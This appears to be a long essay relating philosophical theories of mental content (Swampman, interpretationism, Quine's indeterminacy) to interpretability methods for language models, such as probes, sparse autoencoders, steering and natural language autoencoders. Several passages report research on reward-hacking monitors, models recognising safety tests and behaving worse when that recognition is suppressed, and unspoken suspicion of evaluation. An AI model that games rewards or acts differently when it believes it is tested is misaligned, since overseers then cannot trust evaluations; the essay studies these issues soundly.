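| **History** | The conditions in which the system or its ancestors succeeded or learned | Present causes, so far as they resemble past ones | Contents can differ if the histories differ, even if the duplicates now live side by side |
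| **Structural match** | A match between relations among the states and relations in some domain | Causes and behaviour, unless they select the domain | Same contents, unless the surroundings select the domain |
| **Internal role** | The state's part in the system's own processing | Everything outside the system | Same contents |

### Swampman

Historical theories imply that an exact physical copy of a thinking person could have no thoughts, which many people find incredible. In the paper that contains his sunburn example, Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical copy. This Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson thought that Swampman would not mean anything by the word "house", because Swampman had not learned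 it in a context that would give it a meaning. Davidson could not see how Swampman could have any thoughts at all.

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) points out that she described a similar accident in 1984, but for a different reason. Davidson was concerned that the copy had never learned anything, whereas she was mainly concerned that it had no ancestors. Davidson added in a footnote that Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history, but Millikan thinks reference also requires the right evolutionary history. On her view, Swampman could live with Davidson's wife for decades without ever having a thought about her.

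One objection to historical theories is that we could predict what Swampman would do by treating him as having Davidson's beliefs. Rosa Cao also observes that these theories fit awkwardly with scientific practice, because they make representation depend on how a system came to exist and not just on how it works now. Neuroscientists do not usually check an animal's ancestry before saying that its cells represent something.

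Millikan replies that psychology is about human beings, who form a kind because of their shared history, not a shared inner structure. Students can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog because frogs inherit copies of one another's genes. Swampman has inherited nothing, so we can predict that he will salivate only because he is a copy of Davidson, who did. This may show that Swampman is not human, but it is less convincing as an argument that he has no thoughts. A physiologist could presumably work out from his nerves why his mouth waters at the smell of soup. If a psychologist could similarly work out why he walks to the kitchen, it would be natural to say that he thinks there is soup there.

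Her argument against explaining his thoughts by his present dispositions is better. Suppose Swampman thinks about Davidson's wife because he is disposed to react to her in certain ways. He would react in the same ways to a lookalike if they met, but not to Davidson's wife in a good disguise. A theorist who wants to ignore these cases has to say that they are not part of normal conditions. But conditions at a magicians' convention are normal for human life, with plenty of air and light. Conditions for recognising things also vary from person to person. Millikan can tell a viola from a violin by sight when she is close to it, but not from 30 feet away. She concludes that only a person's history can determine which conditions count.

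This is a serious problem for theories based on normal causes. Appealing to history may not fully solve it, because that leaves open Farkas's question about the woman who has seen only shallow cracks.

Ludwig has a different objection to theories that rely on evolution. If perceiving things required evolved ancestors, we could infer that the theory of evolution was true just from knowing that we perceive things. But biologists needed much more evidence than that. A teleological theorist can reply that people knew they were drinking water long before they knew it contained hydrogen. Anyone who now infers from a glass of water that there is hydrogen in the room relies on a discovery in chemistry, and the inference from perception to evolution would likewise rely on a discovery about perception. Swampman's states would then resemble thoughts without being thoughts, as XYZ resembles water without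 being water.

Shea's reply to the Swampman case is less drastic. According to Landau and Keren, he thinks Swampman has no settled contents at first but can acquire them by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. Shea imagines lightning creating two monkeys. One reaches for a grape and gets it, but the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. Shea thinks neither has made a mistake yet, because nothing yet makes getting the grape count as success. After a few meals, the first monkey reaches as it does partly because reaching that way has fed it. If it then misses a grape, it has failed, and a wrong representation of the grape's position can explain why.

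Many people will feel that the other monkey was mistaken from the start, but that judgement is easier to give up about a monkey's first few minutes than about its whole life. Landau and Keren also find Shea's approach useful for AI models, which did not evolve by natural selection but did learn.

### Being best interpreted

Davidson's verdict on Swampman came from interpretationism, the more general view that a person has a certain belief if the best interpretation of her includes it. Daniel Dennett's version starts from prediction. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and thinks that if this stance works reliably and well enough for some system, the system really has beliefs and desires.

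Davidson was interested in how to understand a speaker whose language is completely unknown. If she accepts a sentence whenever she sees the moon, and only then, it probably means something like "there's the moon". But if she accepts a sentence on a sunny day, it might mean that the sun is shining, or it might mean that it is raining and she is wrong about the weather. An interpreter can't work out both her meanings and her beliefs without assuming that she is mostly right. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything a speaker means and believes.

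If so, the moon's regular effect on the woman not only gives the interpreter evidence that her sentence is about the moon but also helps to make it about the moon. The same was true of sunshine and sunburn, but interpretationism also implies that an interpreter who knew all the relevant facts about a speaker, and interpreted her in the way that best fitted them, could not be wrong about what she meant. A doctor who knew everything about a patient's travels, by contrast, could still be wrong about whether he had malaria.

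Actual interpreters never know all the relevant facts. Davidson says in *First Person Authority* that a hearer can always be seriously mistaken, however easily she seems to understand. She also relies on clues such as the speaker's education and profession. A medical diploma on the wall is a good reason to think that a man knows what "arthritis" means, but he would mean the same by the word if he kept the diploma in a drawer. So even if interpretationism is true, some of an interpreter's evidence doesn't help fix content.

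### Lewis and Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks us to imagine knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. These facts include his particles, his movements, the light and sound he absorbs, his physical history and what would happen to him in other circumstances. The problem is to get from these facts to his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences.

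Lewis proposed six principles that a solution should satisfy as well as possible. Under the principle of charity, Karl should believe roughly what we would have believed given his evidence and training. If everyone Karl knew told him that whales were fish, we should expect him to believe it too. Under the rationalization principle, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make that a good idea. The other four mostly concern his language and require, for example, that he normally says what he believes.

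Lewis said his question about Karl's mind was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out. He imagined a mighty knower who works out Karl's beliefs from the physical facts, but only to dramatize the problem. The knower could try every possible interpretation until one fitted, which would be hopeless as a practical method. Real interpreters have limited information, intelligence and memory, but Lewis considered these limits irrelevant to his question. The principles and the physical facts determine what Karl believes even if nobody ever tries to interpret him.

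Chalmers notes that Davidson's interpreter has only facts about behaviour, whereas Lewis's also has facts about what goes on inside the person being interpreted. He adds that AI researchers are in some ways closer to Lewis's interpreter than psychologists are, because they can know nearly everything about a model's computations. They may still need facts about its environment.

Interpretationism does not settle whether the environment fixes content. Davidson thought the environment does, but Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls Lewis's approach the most explicit and developed internalist strategy he knows. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, explains that he meant beliefs in a narrow sense, determined by brain states and their causal roles. His example is Pierre, who has heard of London only as "Londres" and thinks it is pretty. If Pierre had been psychologically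 the same but had heard of Bristol under that name instead, we would say he believed that Bristol was pretty, but the beliefs Lewis wanted to describe would be unchanged.

But even these beliefs do not depend only on the believer. In one model of Texas Instruments calculator, a certain hardware state amounts to storing the number 6099241494 in register 17. Lewis imagines a defective calculator in which that state no longer has its usual role. He says the calculator still stores the number when in that state, because that is the best interpretation of calculators of that model. A physical duplicate belonging to a different model might therefore store a different number. Similarly, what Karl believes depends partly on how best to interpret people in general. Lewis accepts that others of one's kind make a difference, but thinks the difference is limited.

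### Where the evidence runs out

W. V. Quine, whose work Davidson built on, thought that more than one interpretation would fit even all the evidence. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. She could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". Pointing would not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that would not help either, because she could translate the speakers' expression for "the same as" as "part of the same animal as". Quine argued that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever be disposed to say and still disagree with each other. He concluded that there is no further fact about which manual is right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation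 and Radical Interpretation*, the result is that there is no uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

In the late 1960s Noam Chomsky replied that this was just ordinary underdetermination. Every interesting scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, including theories in physics, yet physicists do not conclude that there is no fact of the matter. Chomsky thought linguists should likewise choose the theory that explains the most and take it to be true until they find a better one.

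Suppose a woman died of a fever centuries ago and nothing remains of her. No test can now show whether she had malaria, but either the parasite was in her blood or it wasn't. Now suppose a man has lost some of his hair, and we can't say whether he is bald even though we know the position of every hair he has left. Here there is probably no hidden fact. Chomsky thought questions about translation were like the question about the woman, and Quine thought they were like the question about the man.

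Quine answered that the indeterminacy of translation was additional to the underdetermination of physics. He thought both manuals would still fit even if we knew the truth about every particle. This is a claim about what the physical facts determine, so it is a possible answer to Lewis's question. If it is true, Chomsky's comparison with physics fails. But the rabbit example does not show this, because it concerns only what people say or would say. Facts about their brains might favour "rabbit", for example if the state behind the word keeps track of a whole animal as different parts of it disappear behind a bush. Quine could reply that we can describe that process in terms of rabbit parts too. He would then need to show that nothing else about the process makes one description better, and something might well do so if content depends on causes, history or internal role.

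Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He thought it hopeless to deny that the meanings of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of their parts, and he allowed that different interpretations might be equally good compromises when none satisfied all the principles perfectly. But he did not believe that two interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly and still assign someone different beliefs. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo and offered little argument for it.

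Davidson was more relaxed, and compared the rival interpretations to the Centigrade and Fahrenheit scales, where 20 on one and 68 on the other are the same temperature. The comparison works fairly well for whole sentences, since there is a rabbit in the field whenever there is an undetached rabbit part there. It works less well for single words, because a rabbit and a part of it, such as an ear, are different things with different weights.

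Quine's conclusion therefore does not follow just because two hypotheses fit all the available evidence. A scientist may be missing a fact that would decide between them. She can conclude that there is nothing to discover only if she has reason to think her evidence includes every fact that could help fix the content.

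## What interpretability methods take from data

Researchers who study AI models know nearly as much about them as Lewis imagined knowing about Karl. They can record every number a model computes, rerun the model as often as they like, and change any of the numbers to see what happens. But the numbers aren't labeled, so to say what they represent, researchers have to use something else, usually a large collection of text or pictures.

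Most of this work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A language model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called the model's activity, and revises the list through a series of layers. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers talk about directions in a model's activity. They call a direction or unit a feature after giving it a meaning. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that people also use "feature" for the property in the input. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" could therefore mean either a vehicle inside the model or its content.

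### Information, use and mistakes

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three conditions that a model's activity must meet to represent a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if certain activity represents whether a noun is plural, it should differ reliably between "key" and "keys", and the difference should help the model continue with "is" or "are". The activity should also be able to indicate a plural when the noun is singular, and so lead the model to the wrong verb.

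Information can be present and do nothing for several reasons. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. Its brain may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which doesn't help it find the food. Information can also be useful but in an awkward format. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process those signals much further before it can easily act on that information. And a state could carry useful information in a convenient format without affecting what the animal does.

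Chalmers connects Harding's first two conditions with theories of content. Information principles concern what causes a state, and use principles concern what the state causes. Researchers study both causes and effects. If a unit is usually active when the input is about cats, that suggests the unit represents cats. If increasing its activity makes the model talk about cats, that effect also suggests the unit represents cats.

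| Method | What researchers supply | What they get | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probes** | Inputs with labels | A classifier's accuracy | Information |
| **Labels from top inputs** | A large body of text or pictures | A description of what activates a feature | Information |
| **Interventions** | A change to the activity, often based on contrasting inputs | A change in the output | Use, and sometimes misrepresentation |
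| **Translation into text** | Recorded activity and sample descriptions | Sentences about the activity | Information, and use if editing the sentences changes the output |

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from a model's activity. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the procedure, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the model, records the activity at some layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, she concludes that the activity carries information about the property.

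Suppose a layer has only three units. Their average activity is (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) for sentences that mention cats and (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) for other sentences. The difference between the averages, (0.6, 0, 0.3), is a direction that can serve as a probe. For a new sentence with activity (0.7, 0.9, 0.3), the probe multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

(0.6 × 0.7) + (0 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.51

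The point halfway between the two averages scores 0.375, so the probe classifies the new sentence as one about cats. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls this "the dumbest possible technique". But its simplicity helps, because a more powerful probe might work out the distinction itself instead of detecting one the model already represents. A powerful enough classifier can find cats in the raw pixels of a photograph, though nobody thinks the pixels represent cats.

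In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised control tasks to detect this problem. They gave every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be 17 and "ran" always 3. These labels play no part in a language model's training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. On a model called ELMo, a linear probe and a small neural network both identified parts of speech with about 97 per cent accuracy. On the control task, the linear probe scored about 71 per cent and the neural network about 93. The neural network's success with parts of speech was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

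A probe can also succeed because of information that was already in the input. For example, the word "the" is enough to determine its own part of speech, without the later layers. *Conditional probing* (2021) deals with this by comparing a probe that gets only a baseline, such as the model's initial encoding of the word, with one that gets both the baseline and a later layer. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the later layer makes available to that kind of probe.

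Research on a model that plays the board game Othello showed that the choice of labels matters as much as the choice of probe. Othello players place discs that are black on one side and white on the other, and flip an opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games. The model received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, but nearly always predicted legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time. Small neural networks had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 25 per cent when applied to an untrained model.

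In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes were about 99 per cent accurate if discs were labelled "mine", for the player about to move, and "yours", for the opponent. The first researchers had probed for colour, which was less readily available in the model, so the encoding of the board looked complicated. A disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turn and white on White's. To work out its colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine them in the necessary way.

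Companies now build monitors from probes. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reports finding a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating on a task. Its probes detect this signal while a model is working. A reliable signal is enough for a monitor, but not enough to support the title's claim that models know they are cheating. The signal could be registering something else that tends to go with cheating, such as an unusually difficult task.

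### Labels from the inputs that activate a feature

With probes, researchers find only what they look for. In another method, they start with a unit in the model, run a large body of text through it, and collect the passages that activate the unit most. A person or another language model then reads the passages and writes a label for the unit. Researchers infer that the unit responds to whatever the passages have in common.

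This often failed for individual neurons, because the passages seemed to have nothing in common. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons stores many features as overlapping directions. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It approximates the activity h as a sum of directions d, each multiplied by a strength f:

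ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The result is a long list of possible features, few of which are active at a time.

Chalmers discusses the best-known example, a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The study's largest autoencoder had 34 million units, about 100 of them active at once. One unit responded especially to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. Just over half of London's boroughs seemed to have their own units. Another unit was active when the model was sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that someone can flatter without having the concept of flattery. The unit's activity might therefore accompany sycophancy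 without representing it.

Nobody can read the passages that activate each of millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source system in which language models write the labels and test them. In one kind of test, a language model uses only the label to predict which new passages activate the feature. The label gets a high score if the predictions are usually right.

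A high score shows that a label describes the inputs well, but it need not show that the network has learned anything. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, after replacing the trained weights with random numbers. In many settings the features received scores similar to those from trained networks. This can happen because even a random network turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to certain words, and a language model can describe them. They recommended routinely comparing results with those from a random network and measuring how abstract the features are. Some labels can still be evidence of learning, since a random network is unlikely to have a single feature for both pictures of a bridge and text about it.

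Labels can also be too specific. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might actually respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. Researchers who look only at the examples that activate the feature most strongly would miss this. The number of features also depends on the researcher. Williams and colleagues explain that a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, and that there is no agreed way to decide which version is right. They doubt that a network must have one correct set of features, because scientists divide things up differently for different purposes.

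Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in October 2026 that researchers had often not needed autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames the confusing neurons in an early image model on its architecture and on weak research tools. When he made ordinary improvements to the architecture but kept the training data and model size the same, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles, and estimated that about 90 per cent of poles had one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this good work but warns against treating the 90 per cent as directly comparable with much lower earlier figures. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study vehicles already in the network instead of ones that a second network constructs,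 but they would still have to look at inputs to learn what to call them.

### Changing the activity

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change the activity that carries it and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues did this with their Othello model. They altered its activity until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activity was unaltered. The method worked about as well for positions that could never occur in a real game.

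This is good evidence that the model uses the information the probe found, but it doesn't show that the model works out the board by one general procedure. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Jennifer Lin, Adam Karvonen and others found many separate rules that each dealt with a small part of the board. The same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello models treated two lists of moves alike if both led to the same position. A model trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly, even though both usually predicted legal moves.

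Removing information from a model can show that the model did not need it. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes on the activity of the language model BERT and deleted the directions the probes used, until no linear probe could recover a property such as part of speech. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. How well a probe could recover a property poorly predicted how much removing it mattered. This is direct evidence that the information a researcher can extract from a model can differ from the information the model uses, though deleting a direction may also remove other information that overlaps with it.

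Causal tracing is a method for locating where a model uses a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J a sentence beginning "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activity in one place at a time. Restoring certain activity in the middle layers was especially effective at bringing "Paris" back. They also edited the model so that it generated text that placed the tower in Rome and advised tourists to fly there. But Chalmers notes that the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called" to complete. So the edit changed how the model continued text that mentioned the tower, but perhaps not a general belief about where the tower is.

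Researchers also steer models by adding a direction to their activity or subtracting one. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge obsessively. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual safety tests, but it was also good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising them, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent.

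That result shows that activity along this direction can affect behaviour. It leaves some doubt about what the direction represents, because subtracting it could also change, for example, the model's general caution. Researchers usually find such directions by contrasting two sets of inputs, and any other difference between the sets can end up in the direction too. A strong intervention may also push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Comparing the effect with that of a random direction of the same size helps rule out general disruption.

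Features that respond to a topic do not always steer the model towards it. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour. We would expect this if a label based on inputs describes only what is upstream of the feature.

### Translating activity into text

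Other researchers train a language model to describe another model's activity in ordinary sentences. *LatentQA*, for example, trains one to answer open-ended questions about that activity. This requires examples with known answers, which researchers can get by instructing the model being studied to behave in a certain way. They then have to hope that the training carries over to cases where nobody knows the answer.

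In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that doesn't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they are studying. Training repeats these steps:

1. The researchers run text through the original model and record its activity for one token at one layer.
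2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activity and writes a description of it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activity.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it more accurate.

As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, researchers cannot check a description directly because they don't know what the activity encodes. They check the reconstruction instead. The measure is the fraction of variance explained:

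1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activity)

Always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The systems started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Without initial training on example descriptions, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained the two copies on these descriptions. The paper acknowledges that the instructions to Claude were leading. Later training can make the verbalizer's descriptions more informative, but their style and vocabulary come partly from Claude's guesses about another model.

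A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The two copies might develop a private code in which words lack their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. The verbalizer might also just repeat the input. The reconstructor is built from the original model's layers, so it could recompute much of the activity if it had the whole input. The descriptions are too short to copy a long text in full, but they sometimes quote parts of it. A description could therefore score highly by reporting what the text says, without revealing what the model does with it.

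The descriptions also contain false claims. Given a text about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. All these checks covered claims about the input, which anyone can read. It is harder to find out whether claims about the model's own processing are equally reliable.

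Researchers can test such a claim by editing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it began the second line, the description of its activity already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and the carrot with cheese. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the edit, usually ending in "mouse" or "house".

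The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activity to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Neither word is a number, so the activity seems to have carried information about the reward that the model used to choose its answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

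The researchers also used the descriptions to look for cases in which Claude suspected a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, and more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never voiced any suspicion. The percentage rose when the researchers steered Claude towards the idea of being tested, and generally fell when they made the test questions more realistic. We would expect both changes if the measure tracks suspicion. But the percentages are not estimates of how strongly Claude suspects a test, and they would presumably have been higher if the researchers had taken 1,000 tokens from each response instead of 50.

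Sometimes a description leads researchers to evidence they can check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the question mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they found such examples in the data. This supports treating the descriptions as clues to what had gone wrong, but it doesn't verify every statement in them.

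A verbalizer is a whole language model, so it may infer things that the activity doesn't encode. A linear probe is much less able to do this. But a verbalizer can report things nobody thought to look for, and can use information that isn't encoded linearly.

Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this kind of work more weight. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team has shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning reveals less. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but Lindsey does not consider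 them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Some false details are tolerable if a person investigates a monitor's warnings. Missed warnings are a more serious problem, and some information may be in a form that a model cannot put into words.

### What would count as a mistake

Harding's condition about misrepresentation is difficult to test because researchers have to know what the activity ought to indicate, which a correlation doesn't show. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that swap left and right. She reaches to the wrong side, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where things are. But her visual states carry as much information about those places as they would without the glasses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adds that, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there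 is one. If representing were just carrying information in that sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

The Othello experiments come closest to meeting the condition. Suppose the moves so far have put a black disc on a square, and researchers alter the model's internal activity to indicate a white one. The model then predicts moves that would be legal if the disc were white. If the activity represents the board, it now misrepresents that square, and the mistake explains the illegal moves. Researchers can say this with some confidence because they know the moves and the rules. A better test would start with illegal moves that the model predicts without interference, and check whether the probe decodes a board on which they would be legal.

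With most features, the correct answer is less obvious. For example, other bridges sometimes activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The feature may be misrepresenting them, or it may represent a broader category that includes them, in which case there is no mistake. Sebastian's cracks and shadows present the same problem. Using a probe does not avoid it, because the labels in the probe's training data set the standard for correctness. When the probe disagrees with a label, the researcher has to decide whether the model got the input wrong, the probe misclassified the activity, or the activity never represented the labeled property.

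Chalmers suggests that the possibility of misrepresentation is a test that any theory of content should pass, more than a principle for determining content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not include it among its criteria. Harding, like Shea, wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. The paper replies that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representation need not mention mistakes. Leaving them out may be reasonable when deciding whether a model has representations at all. But anyone who says what a particular feature represents is giving it accuracy conditions, and so still has to say when it would be wrong.

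## How the two readings change what a feature label claims

Companies that run AI models routinely create something like the Twin Earth thought experiment. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. After training, a company can copy the weights exactly and run one copy for a hospital and another for a games studio.

The copies differ from Oscar and his twin in two ways. First, they came from the same training run, so they share a history up to the moment of copying. If history fixes content, they will normally have the same contents, and only a theory that appeals to present surroundings can assign them different ones. Second, their activity differs as soon as they start work, because one reads about patients and the other about dragons, whereas Oscar and his twin always receive the same stimulation. Given the same text, though, the copies would go through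 the same internal states, as long as neither had further training.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a case in which the input also stays the same. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a short while hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw" when people ask for the capital of Poland. Its weights, input and internal states are the same as before the move.

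### Training, labelling and deployment

A language model's "environment" could be the data it learned from, the data researchers used to label its features, or the setting where people now use it. The three are easy to confuse because all may be the same kind of text. Training data matter most under historical theories of content, while the present setting matters most under causal ones.

The labelling data are the passages that researchers run through a model to find and name its features. Researchers usually choose these passages after training, and the choice doesn't change the model's weights. If one team uses newspapers and another uses novels, they may give the same direction different labels. On most theories, though, the direction's content can't depend on which team labelled it first, so the passages are only evidence about that content.

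This evidence can be misleading. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) warns that when researchers train a sparse autoencoder on text unlike anything the model learned from, it often picks up quirks of that text instead of patterns in the model. Probes raise a similar worry. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that the training data for probes that monitor models in use are almost always synthetic. Sometimes whoever generates the examples knows which concept the probe should detect but nothing about the text the probe will be used on.

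Autoencoders trained on different text may find different directions, so two teams with different labels may be describing different vehicles, and both could be right. Labelled examples can also help shape the model itself, if developers reward it for getting low scores from a probe trained on them. A historical theory can then count those examples among the facts that fix content.

### A feature for security flaws

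Chalmers mentions that Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was supposed to encode that some code is unsafe. Such a label can be hard to interpret, as an invented example shows.

Suppose researchers examine the 100 training passages that activate a feature most strongly, find a security flaw in 95 of them, and label the feature "security flaw". A firm then uses a copy of the model to review its own code. Every file contains a template that builds a database command by joining pieces of text. Building a command this way is a security flaw if an outsider can supply one of the pieces, but the template's pieces are all fixed, so it is harmless. Of the next 100 times the feature is active, 90 are on the template and 10 are on real flaws.

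The model need not have changed. Perhaps the feature always responded both to flaws and to harmless code that looked like them, and the five exceptions in the training data were such lookalikes. The firm's code just contains many more of them.

Something similar happens with real models. *SAGE* (2026), which uses a sparse autoencoder to look for vulnerable code, reports that signs of a vulnerability in a model's activity are weak and that stronger features, such as syntax, often dominate them. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) examined 1,147 cases in which a model wrongly reported a vulnerability. In 427 of them, the model gave the right answer when only the code's format changed, so it was apparently responding partly to how the code looked.

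Theorists could describe the firm's copy of the feature in at least four ways.

| What fixes the content | What the feature represents at the firm | When it responds to the template | When it responds to a real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its role inside the model** | Code that looks open to attack | Accurate | Accurate |
| **Training** | A security flaw | Mistaken | Accurate |
| **Present surroundings** | The template | Accurate | Mistaken |
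| **Partly the theorist's purpose** | Whatever the most useful label says | Depends on the label | Depends on the label |

The first row is what Segal might say, by analogy with his "crackdow". The feature had a broader content all along, so it was right about the five lookalikes in the training data and is right about the template. The researchers chose too narrow a label because nearly all the suspicious code they looked at was flawed.

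The third row has the odd result that the feature is now wrong whenever it responds to a real flaw. A theorist could say instead that it represents "template or flaw", but that brings back the disjunction problem. It is also unclear how far the present surroundings extend. Suppose 1,000 firms use copies of the model, and the feature is active 100 times at each. At 999 of them, 95 activations are on flaws, and at the firm with the template only 10 are. Then 94,915 of the 100,000 activations are on flaws, or about 95 per cent. If the surroundings include every firm, the feature still represents flaws and is wrong about the template, but if they include only the firm with the template, its content has changed. Morton's example of the visitor to the world of bent light raised much the same problem, because nobody could say when new contents replaced her old ones.

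The last row is Egan's view that the label is a gloss. "Security flaw" might help explain why the model is generally good at reviewing code, and "code that joins text into commands" might help explain why it does badly at this firm. Egan would not say that either label gives the feature's one true content.

### What training rewarded

The 95 per cent figure is not enough to support the claim in the second row. For that claim to be true, training must also have kept the feature because it responded to flaws rather than to something that usually occurs with them.

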